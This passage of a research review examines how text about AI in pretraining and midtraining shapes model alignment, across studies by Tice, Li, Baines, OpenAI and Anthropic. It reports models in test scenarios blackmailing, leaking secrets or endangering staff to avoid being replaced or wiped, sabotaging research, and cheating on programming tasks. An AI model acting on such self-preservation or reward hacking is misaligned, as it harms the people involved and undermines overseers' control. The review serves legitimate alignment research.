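Swapping base models can't show which part of pretraining causes a difference. To find out, researchers have to choose the pretraining text themselves. In an early attempt, Korbak, Shi and colleagues pretrained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens, using several methods to discourage toxic language (*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, 2023).

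Conditional training worked best overall. The researchers used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model learned to predict all the text, including the markers. To generate text, the researchers started with the "good" marker, so the model continued with the kind of text that usually followed it. The average toxicity of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. The model could still learn about language and the world from the offensive sentences, but it learned to write them only after the "bad" marker.

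Korbak and colleagues also took models with ordinary pretraining and introduced the markers only during fine-tuning. This reduced toxicity much less than using the markers throughout pretraining, even when fine-tuning used 1.6 billion tokens, almost half as many as in the full pretraining run. They concluded that a model does better to learn good behaviour from the start than to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it.

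The models were tiny, though, and continued text rather than answering users. The researchers also measured toxicity with the same classifier that had assigned the markers, so the models may partly have learned to avoid whatever that classifier flags.

### Text about AI

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI, from technical papers on deceptive models to films about murderous robots. A model that learns from them how AIs tend to behave might behave that way when told it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They use the term "alignment prior" for the mixture of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a particular persona. This is the part of the pretrained prior that concerns how the persona behaves.

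To test the idea, they trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. The first model had ordinary web text. For the second, a program removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two had the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices, behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents included news articles, research papers, lectures and film summaries, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

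The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers had used 2,671 of the scenarios to generate the synthetic documents and held out another 1,503, drawn from a textbook on AI safety. All four models went through the same SFT and DPO. For the test, the researchers prompted the tuned models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

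| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, scenarios used for documents | Base model, other scenarios | Tuned model, scenarios used for documents | Tuned model, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. They lowered the rate by 36 percentage points in the base model, and 25 points of that difference remained after identical tuning. Removing text about AI helped much less. A model trained without such text sees few examples of AI misbehaving, but it also sees few examples of AI handling these situations well.

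The evidence that ordinary web text teaches bad behaviour is weaker than it may appear from the table. A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. The ordinary model leaned towards one answer position more than the others did, so its score of 45% could come largely from having no clear preference between the aligned and misaligned options.

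But documents about misbehaving AI can create a preference for misaligned actions. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only near the end of base training, the base model chose the misaligned action 67% to 74% of the time, well above chance.

### Why bad examples might help

The model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining was the worst of the four before tuning. After tuning, it misbehaved less often than the ordinary model, both with a prompt asking for good behaviour (21% compared with 34%) and without one (27% compared with 35%).

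*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the share of pretraining text that came from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. Without intervention, the models became more toxic as the share rose from 0% to 20%. But when the researchers steered the models' activations away from toxicity, their output became less toxic as the share rose from 0% to 10%. Prompting a model to avoid toxicity also worked better after pretraining with 10% toxic data than with clean data.

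A model trained on plenty of abusive text may represent abuse more distinctly, which would make it easier to suppress without affecting much else. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of accounts of AI deception may recognise deception more reliably, so tuning that discourages it has a clearer target. Conditional training may also benefit in this way, since the model learns what bad text looks like as well as when to avoid writing it.

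This explanation does not fit all of Tice and colleagues' results. When they added the bad examples only near the end of base training, the tuned models chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. Exposure this late may leave the link between AI and misconduct too strong for tuning to overcome, while earlier exposure may teach the concept and leave time for the link to weaken. The version with earlier exposure also had about ten times as many synthetic tokens.

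Another unexplained result is that the model with bad examples throughout became considerably less misaligned early in midtraining, although the share of bad examples had not changed. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so they can't rule out that some of this was chance. The error margins they report come from rewording the questions, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

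### How much the scenarios measure

The test questions are close to the added documents. For each of the 2,671 scenarios, the training data for the model with good examples included an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and made the right one. The effect was about as large on the other scenarios, which are a fairer test, but they come from the same field and cover many of the same dangers.

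Choosing an answer from two options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. A model might choose the answer in which an AI accepts being shut down, then work around a shutdown that interrupts an assigned task. Tice and colleagues could not test this because their models were too weak to carry out long tasks.

Some of their other results suggest that the documents had a fairly narrow effect. Scores on a standard personality questionnaire barely changed. Fiction about kind and reliable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, improved results on the scenarios much less than the targeted documents did. When the researchers fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on good examples.

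The last result is some evidence against the hope that good examples in pretraining will give a model a robustly good character. A defender of the persona selection model could reply, though no one has tested this, that bad advice brings out a type of human character that documents about AI would not have changed.

The comparison may also understate what post-training can do. The safety examples in the SFT and DPO data were mostly about harmful requests from users, whereas the scenarios were about an AI that deceives people or seeks power. This probably explains why tuning did nothing to improve the model with good examples. Low rates are possible without any of these documents. With the same prompt, two finished models from other developers, OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time, respectively. Their pretraining and tuning both differed from those of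 the four models, so these results don't show which stage was responsible.

The difference between the four models at least persisted through further training on multiple-choice questions and Python. Each model stayed close to the rate it had after tuning and showed no sign of returning to the base model's behaviour.

### Removing knowledge

Filtering seems better suited to limiting what a model knows than to improving how it behaves. Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues (2025) as evidence that rigorous filtering of pretraining data can leave a model knowing very little about chosen technical subjects. If a model has never learned a dangerous laboratory procedure, neither a clever prompt nor light tuning on unrelated examples can bring it out.

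Conduct is harder to remove by filtering the training data because a model can learn it from many sources. A model that has read nothing about deceptive AI has still read about deceptive people. Not knowing about deception also doesn't make a model honest. Filtering out text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices only to 31%, and the model still had to learn good conduct from another source.

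The two aims can conflict. The experiments with toxic text suggest that some exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to correct, but a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning might help the model evade that monitoring. Tice and colleagues therefore suggest that developers might add good examples, put accounts of bad behaviour in a better context and remove only the most harmful details.

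### Giving the assistant a voice from the start

Most of the text in Tice and colleagues' experiment was about AI systems in general. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to put the assistant's own character into the pretraining data. They wrote a list of principles, which they call a constitution, and had another model add short comments to about 10% of the documents. Each comment followed a special marker and was written in the first person, judging the preceding text by those principles. During SFT, the assistant's answers followed the same marker and included similar reflections.

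They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The data for one model included the comments throughout pretraining, the data for another included the same comments only at the end, and the data for a third included none. All three then went through the same SFT. The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone has fabricated the results of a trial for a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug.

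The version with comments throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the version with none. Adding comments only at the end did not improve results on these dilemmas. In smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage over ordinary pretraining was only about 2 points. The advantage may therefore grow with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

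Minder and colleagues also tested whether information from pretraining reaches the assistant's answers. They removed every example that cited certain articles of the constitution from the SFT data, then asked the models questions to which those articles were relevant. The model with comments throughout still cited the missing articles, at 21% of its usual rate on average. The ordinary model, whose training data never mentioned them, did not cite them at all.

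The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on using SFT answers that resembled the comments in pretraining. With the original answers from standard datasets, most of the benefit disappeared, presumably because SFT had not connected the assistant with the character in the comments. An experiment that varied only one of the two stages could therefore have made that stage seem solely responsible for the good choices.

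Adding the comments at the end, however, protected models against attempts to trick them into harmful answers at least as well as adding them throughout. This protection collapsed when the researchers removed the refusal direction from the models' activations, but the models with early comments still did better on the dilemmas. This again suggests that refusal is easier to change than a model's broader judgements.

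These results seem to conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, who found that good examples worked well even when added late. The difference may be partly because the documents Tice and colleagues used covered the situations in the test. A short stage of training may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations, while applying principles to new ones may take longer exposure. The studies also used different models, documents and tuning, so this is only a guess.

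Minder and colleagues' conclusion that post-training can't install values the model did not learn in pretraining is stronger than their evidence supports. They used only SFT, on 300,000 short conversations, and their comparison between early and late comments is little evidence of what a long run of preference training could achieve. OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits changed broad behaviour with a reward alone, although the model may have already learned the relevant concepts in pretraining.

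### A difference that SFT conceals

Developers often test a model after SFT to decide whether it is ready for preference training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that two models can pass the same tests at this point and then respond differently to preference training because they were trained on different data at the end of pretraining.

One experiment started with six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters. Each copy was trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount in its earlier training, from a different source. One source was ordinary web text, for instance, and another was harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards their scores for refusal, following instructions and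 general ability were within about a point of each other.

DPO on a general preference dataset then made the models refuse harmful requests less often. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the model trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the model trained on safety text. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task produced a similar difference, although both models learned the task equally well. The other four sources, including documents about how AI should behave, gave little or no protection against the drop in refusals.

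Lu and colleagues trained models on the same two sets of text in opposite orders, and the safety text protected them only when it came last. The protection almost disappeared when the final text was a few hundredths of a per cent of the size of the earlier training data. For a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens, 500 million more would probably make little difference, but many developers now use midtraining stages far larger than that.

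## Experiments that add a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning

Repeating pretraining to test one idea is expensive, so many researchers take a finished base model and add a short stage of midtraining. They train it on articles, reports and stories written to describe how an AI behaves and why, rather than on conversations between a user and an assistant. They then fine-tune each version of the model in the same way, so the finished models differ only in the midtraining documents.

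This design is especially useful for studying how fine-tuning generalises. Fine-tuning examples are often consistent with several lessons, and midtraining can make a model more likely to learn one of them. In several experiments, models generalised the way the midtraining documents suggested. But later training can easily override the effect, and it is often clearer in a model's statements about its values than in its behaviour.

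### Identical fine-tuning, different values

Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. These examples are equally consistent with a general preference for affordable things, a fondness for American culture, and a taste in cheese alone.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether midtraining changes how a model generalises from the same fine-tuning data. The researchers wrote two model specs, which are documents setting out how a developer wants a model to behave. One spec explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained them by pro-American values. The researchers midtrained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents discussing each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred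 cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that were midtrained on the documents but not fine-tuned on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

Bayes' rule suggests why the documents could matter so much here. Write A for the hypothesis that the assistant values affordability and U for the hypothesis that it values American culture. Then

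P(A | cheese) / P(U | cheese) = [P(A) / P(U)] · [P(cheese | A) / P(cheese | U)]

If both values predict the cheese conversations equally well, the last ratio is 1, and fine-tuning doesn't change the odds, however many conversations the developer adds. If the documents have made affordability nine times as likely as the alternative, it stays nine times as likely after fine-tuning. Neural networks don't literally apply this rule, but it shows how midtraining could determine which value a model learns when the fine-tuning data fits both.

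Li and colleagues then tried a more serious problem. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. They wrote a spec explaining why an AI should not protect itself in such ways. The spec discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with one question and one answer, nothing like the test. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

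| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The comparison method in the second row is based on deliberative alignment, in which a model learns from examples of reasoning about the rules before answering. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning without written reasoning also outperformed this method. The models therefore seem to have learned something from the documents that they could use in a new setting and had not learned from the conversations alone.

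The advantage of midtraining depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues kept the midtraining at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Midtraining let Qwen2.5 reach a given result with about 40 times fewer examples. For Qwen3, the reduction was about 60-fold without written reasoning and 10-fold with it. But with the most data, Qwen3 did nearly as well without the midtraining documents as with them when the examples included reasoning. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving by then, so the test could no longer show much difference between them. Li and colleagues infer from this that midtraining may add little when a model gets a great deal of reasoning training.

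The agent experiment is also a less direct test of pretraining than the cheese experiment. In a reply to comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers said they used instruction-tuned models for it to find out whether the method would improve production models. Those models already behaved like assistants before they were trained on any of the documents.

### What happens when fine-tuning disagrees

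Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated both experiments as closely as the available data allowed. Their measurements on the models Li and colleagues released were close to the published rates of harmful action, but the cheese result was less consistent.

A model that reads many documents about affordability may come to like cheap things whether or not it later learns about cheese. To show that the documents change how it learns from the cheese conversations, researchers need to compare four versions. Let T be how strongly a model shows the value. The interaction is

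[T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

and it is positive if the documents have a larger effect when the cheese conversations follow. Baines and colleagues calculated it for both values in six models. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally so in one, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. Llama showed a strong interaction for pro-American values but none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. With only one training run for each version, some of this variation may be chance. The cheese experiment still shows what can happen, but it doesn't show that it usually will.

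The main experiment tested how much contrary evidence was needed to override the documents. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which ranks crews by qualifications and by how few voyages they have had, and does not mention price. Another set described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens from one set or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments in which both rules picked the same crew.

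When the two rules later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 examples, or 2% of the data, favouring the opposite rule from the one in each model's documents. After this, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

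Bayes' rule roughly predicts that so few examples could outweigh so many documents. Only the 164 conflicting examples help distinguish the two rules, because the other 8,028 fit both. If the documents put the odds at 9 to 1 for the charter, and each conflicting example is five times as likely under the profit rule, two examples are enough to make the profit rule more likely. By the same reasoning, 164 examples should have made both models nearly certain of the profit rule. They did not, so the documents had some lasting influence.

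Real fine-tuning data usually contains some examples that contradict the spec. Baines and colleagues added such examples to the email-agent experiment and found a milder version of the same problem. With midtraining, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful action rose from 6% with no such examples to 31% when they made up 2% of the data, and to 67%, about the original model's rate, when they made up 20%. Without midtraining, the rate was already 65% when they made up 2%. The midtraining documents therefore gave some protection, but not enough to make careless fine-tuning safe.

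### Stories about AI before reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests a larger model with much more demanding later training. OpenAI used the documents from Tice and colleagues in which an AI faces a choice between good and bad conduct.

OpenAI took a pretrained model the size of its o4-mini reasoning model and made three versions. One was midtrained on about 340 million tokens of stories in which an AI behaves well, another on the same amount of stories in which an AI behaves badly, and the third had no midtraining. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the stories.

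On multiple-choice questions like those the stories were based on, the model trained on good examples scored highest and the one trained on bad examples lowest, as expected. The gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on questions taken from a textbook. On five of seven tests in a chat format, the models trained on good and bad examples had similar scores. On the other two, the model trained on good examples was less inclined to blackmail someone, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark about concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

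Both midtrained models did at least as well as the model without midtraining on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that stories about misconduct may make the subject more salient to a model, whatever the AI in them does. If so, the documents changed the salience of misconduct more than the model's inclination to engage in it. This would fit the earlier finding that some exposure to bad text can make bad behaviour easier to correct.

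The models then worked as agents on tasks that gave them an incentive to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming problems. The three versions had indistinguishable average scores on these tests, although individual results differed. The model trained on good examples was the best at not falsifying logs but the worst on a task about checking long documents. More reinforcement learning had a larger effect than either set of stories and improved scores on every chat test except blackmail.

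OpenAI presents these as early results. They come from one dataset and one training run of each kind, and 340 million tokens may be too few for a model of this size. A model trained on many stories about AI safety may also be better at recognising a safety test, which could improve its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

### How quickly a new value fades

Other kinds of later training besides reasoning training can also weaken the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach compassion towards animals. Ordinary assistant training largely ignores this subject, which makes it easier to tell where a change came from. They generated a few thousand documents, such as institutional reports, that linked being a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant with concern for other species. For comparison, they generated questions about animals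 with compassionate answers. They trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the two kinds of data and tested both with 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management.

| Further training on general instructions | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 samples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 samples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

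The documents had a much larger effect at first, but most of the advantage disappeared after 2,500 samples unrelated to animals, and essentially all of it after 5,000. The drop from 76.8% to 47.9% looks like forgetting. Between 2,500 and 5,000 samples, however, both models' scores rose and the second model caught up, which does not look like forgetting. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the later training helped the second model partly because it used a different format from their own questions and answers.

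The initial comparison also favours the documents, because the model trained on them learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens. The other model learned from 0.19 million, as it was trained only on its short answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how long a value lasts than about which format teaches it best. The experiment also started from an instruction-tuned model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues, who started from base models, saw more lasting effects, and think the order of training might explain the difference.

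The subject of the later training matters too. In a follow-up, *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned copies of a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned from similar documents, using 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or programming. On 30 questions in English, the model scored 60.2% before this training, 35.7% after the helpfulness examples and 65.2% after the programming ones. Programming data left the value intact, possibly because it has little to do with how a model talks about moral questions. Helpfulness data directly changes how the assistant answers people, so it may overwrite much more of what the documents taught.

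This is evidence against the simple view that each step of further training weakens a value. It also makes OpenAI's result harder to interpret, because the later training there used mathematics, code and reasoning questions, which might have been expected to leave the effect of the stories intact. But the two studies can't be compared directly because their models and amounts of training were so different.

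### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in their documents, their later training and their tests, and each of these seems to account for part of the disagreement.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reasons for following a spec | Conversations that follow the spec | Large improvement in agents |
| Baines and colleagues | Clerks who follow a charter | Assignments that fit both rules | Charter followed 90% of the time, or 13% with 2% contrary examples |
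| OpenAI | Stories of good or bad choices by AI | Mathematics, code and reasoning | Effect on similar questions, but not on agents overall |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Reports linking AI with compassion | General instructions | Advantage gone after 5,000 samples |

The large improvement came when fine-tuning showed the assistant acting on the values in the documents. The later training in the OpenAI and compassion studies contained nothing designed to do this. Minder and colleagues' first-person comments lost most of their benefit when the SFT answers didn't resemble them. Documents may teach a model how an assistant should behave without making it apply that to itself.

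Even good demonstrations don't fully teach a model the rules they leave out. Baines and colleagues' charter had seven clauses that could decide a case, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples covered only five. All the models learned those five perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 19% to 53%, but Gemma 3 27B's only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that worked through examples of those two clauses. This matters because developers hope midtraining will cover situations for which they have no examples.

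Reinforcement learning can weaken the effect even when it uses the same tasks as SFT. In another model, Gemma 4 26B, the charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points after SFT on the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on them. When the model could reason before answering, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway, so it had evidently retained the documents' content.

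Other results show the same gap between knowing a value and acting on it. After the 164 contrary examples had changed GLM-4.5-Air's decisions, it still knew the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, about as often as before. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that Gemini 3 Flash could list the traits described in its documents before it reliably showed them in conversation. After weeks of failed attempts, the team got midtraining to improve results on most of its safety tests, while fine-tuning on conversations improved results on all of them.

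The tests also vary in difficulty. A multiple-choice question mentions the issue and includes the right answer among the options, while an agent has to notice the issue in the middle of other work. Cho and colleagues (2026), cited by Baines and colleagues, midtrained models on material about Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The material helped in several settings, but its effect was weaker after SFT when the models had to resist active pressure or resolve a conflict. Models may well learn to state a value separately from learning to hold to it under pressure.

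### New associations and old ones

The researchers had invented the world of the trading clerks, so little of what the models already believed conflicted with the documents about it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to change the association between cheating and bad character, which pretraining had probably made strong. They tested whether training on documents beforehand could serve the same purpose as an inoculation prompt, so that a model could learn to cheat on programming tasks without becoming misaligned in other ways.

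Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model's responses reflected this view on every measure they tried. It described cheating favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming problems that could be solved only by cheating.

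The model became more misaligned than one that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 in different runs on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. An inoculation prompt, by contrast, prevented the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny suggest that reading so many documents about cheating may have strengthened the model's association between cheating and misconduct, even though the documents argued against that link. When the documents connected cheating with particular ethical views that the model had not associated with it before, reinforcement learning did bring out those views.

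In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a base model with 120 billion parameters, using an invented word to avoid existing associations. They trained the model on documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly in the special context named by this token but behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice, always with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token.

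The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same instructions but not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model trained on the documents still learned harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in German. This is good evidence that a belief learned from text can limit what a model learns from later training. However, the method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning could bring the bad behaviour back. An ordinary inoculation prompt, which needs no midtraining, worked at least as well.

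### Why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail

The experiments so far show that text about AI can affect a tuned model's behaviour. It is harder to show that such text caused a particular fault in a deployed model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, try to do this for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests.

In one version of the test, the model works as an email agent with the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is about to wipe it, and that the person in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Some models reasoned that being wiped would stop them from pursuing their goal, and threatened to reveal the affair.

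Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Claude might have generalised badly from other training, such as that on difficult tasks. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model acted as pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act. They now think this gap is largely responsible. In their account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction stories often go.

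The safety training for Claude 4 had a clear gap, because nearly all of it consisted of ordinary conversations, none of which had the model using tools as an agent. In a similar test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have shaped the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of an AI, which fits the persona selection model.

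The researchers also tried to change that general idea directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI characters who act according to Claude's constitution, then ran SFT on general conversations. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without them.

Other remedies used fine-tuning. The next table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

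| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in scenarios like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more explanation of the AI's values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the correct behaviour in a situation much like the test, yet this data helped only a little. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. The advice data worked as well with far fewer tokens, although in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave an opinion. The quality of the advice data also mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly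 better than with no added data.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test might have concluded that the underlying problem was gone.

Training on documents alone, a large collection about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AI characters, also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the researchers added more text, up to about 350 million tokens. Models that gave better answers to open questions about the constitution also blackmailed less, so they had learned more than how to recite it. But the models' answers about what they themselves believe still differed somewhat from their answers about what Claude believes, which suggests that they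 had not fully taken on the character.

To test whether these gains would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model, training three of them on constitutional documents, and then gave all four the same reinforcement learning. All four became better behaved, and the three trained on the documents kept their advantage. OpenAI's contrasting result may be due to the kind of reinforcement learning each company used. Anthropic chose environments that reward harmless behaviour, so the later training reinforced what the documents taught, whereas OpenAI's training on mathematics and code did not.

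That choice also weakens the case against the rival explanations. Kutasov and colleagues argue that if Claude's training had caused the blackmail, reinforcement learning should have made their models worse, and it made them better. But they used only environments aimed at harmlessness, which they expected to be the most likely to reduce misconduct. The result is some evidence that harmlessness training did not cause the blackmail, but little evidence about the large amount of training on difficult tasks, where a model might learn to pursue a goal by any means available.

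A successful remedy also does not identify the cause. Training on stories about admirable AI characters could reduce blackmail even if the model learned to blackmail during reinforcement learning. The effect of the name has another possible explanation too, since an unfamiliar name may make the scenario look more like fiction, where the model's actions have no real consequences.

Nobody has tested the claim about science fiction by removing science fiction from Claude's pretraining data, and Tice and colleagues' results for ordinary web text give the claim only weak support. A test that needs less compute would be to run the blackmail scenario on copies of Claude 4 saved throughout its original training. If the blackmail rate was already high after the first instruction tuning and changed little afterwards, the pretrained prior would be a likely source. If the rate rose while the model was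 learning to complete difficult tasks, the explanation that Kutasov and colleagues set aside would become much more plausible.
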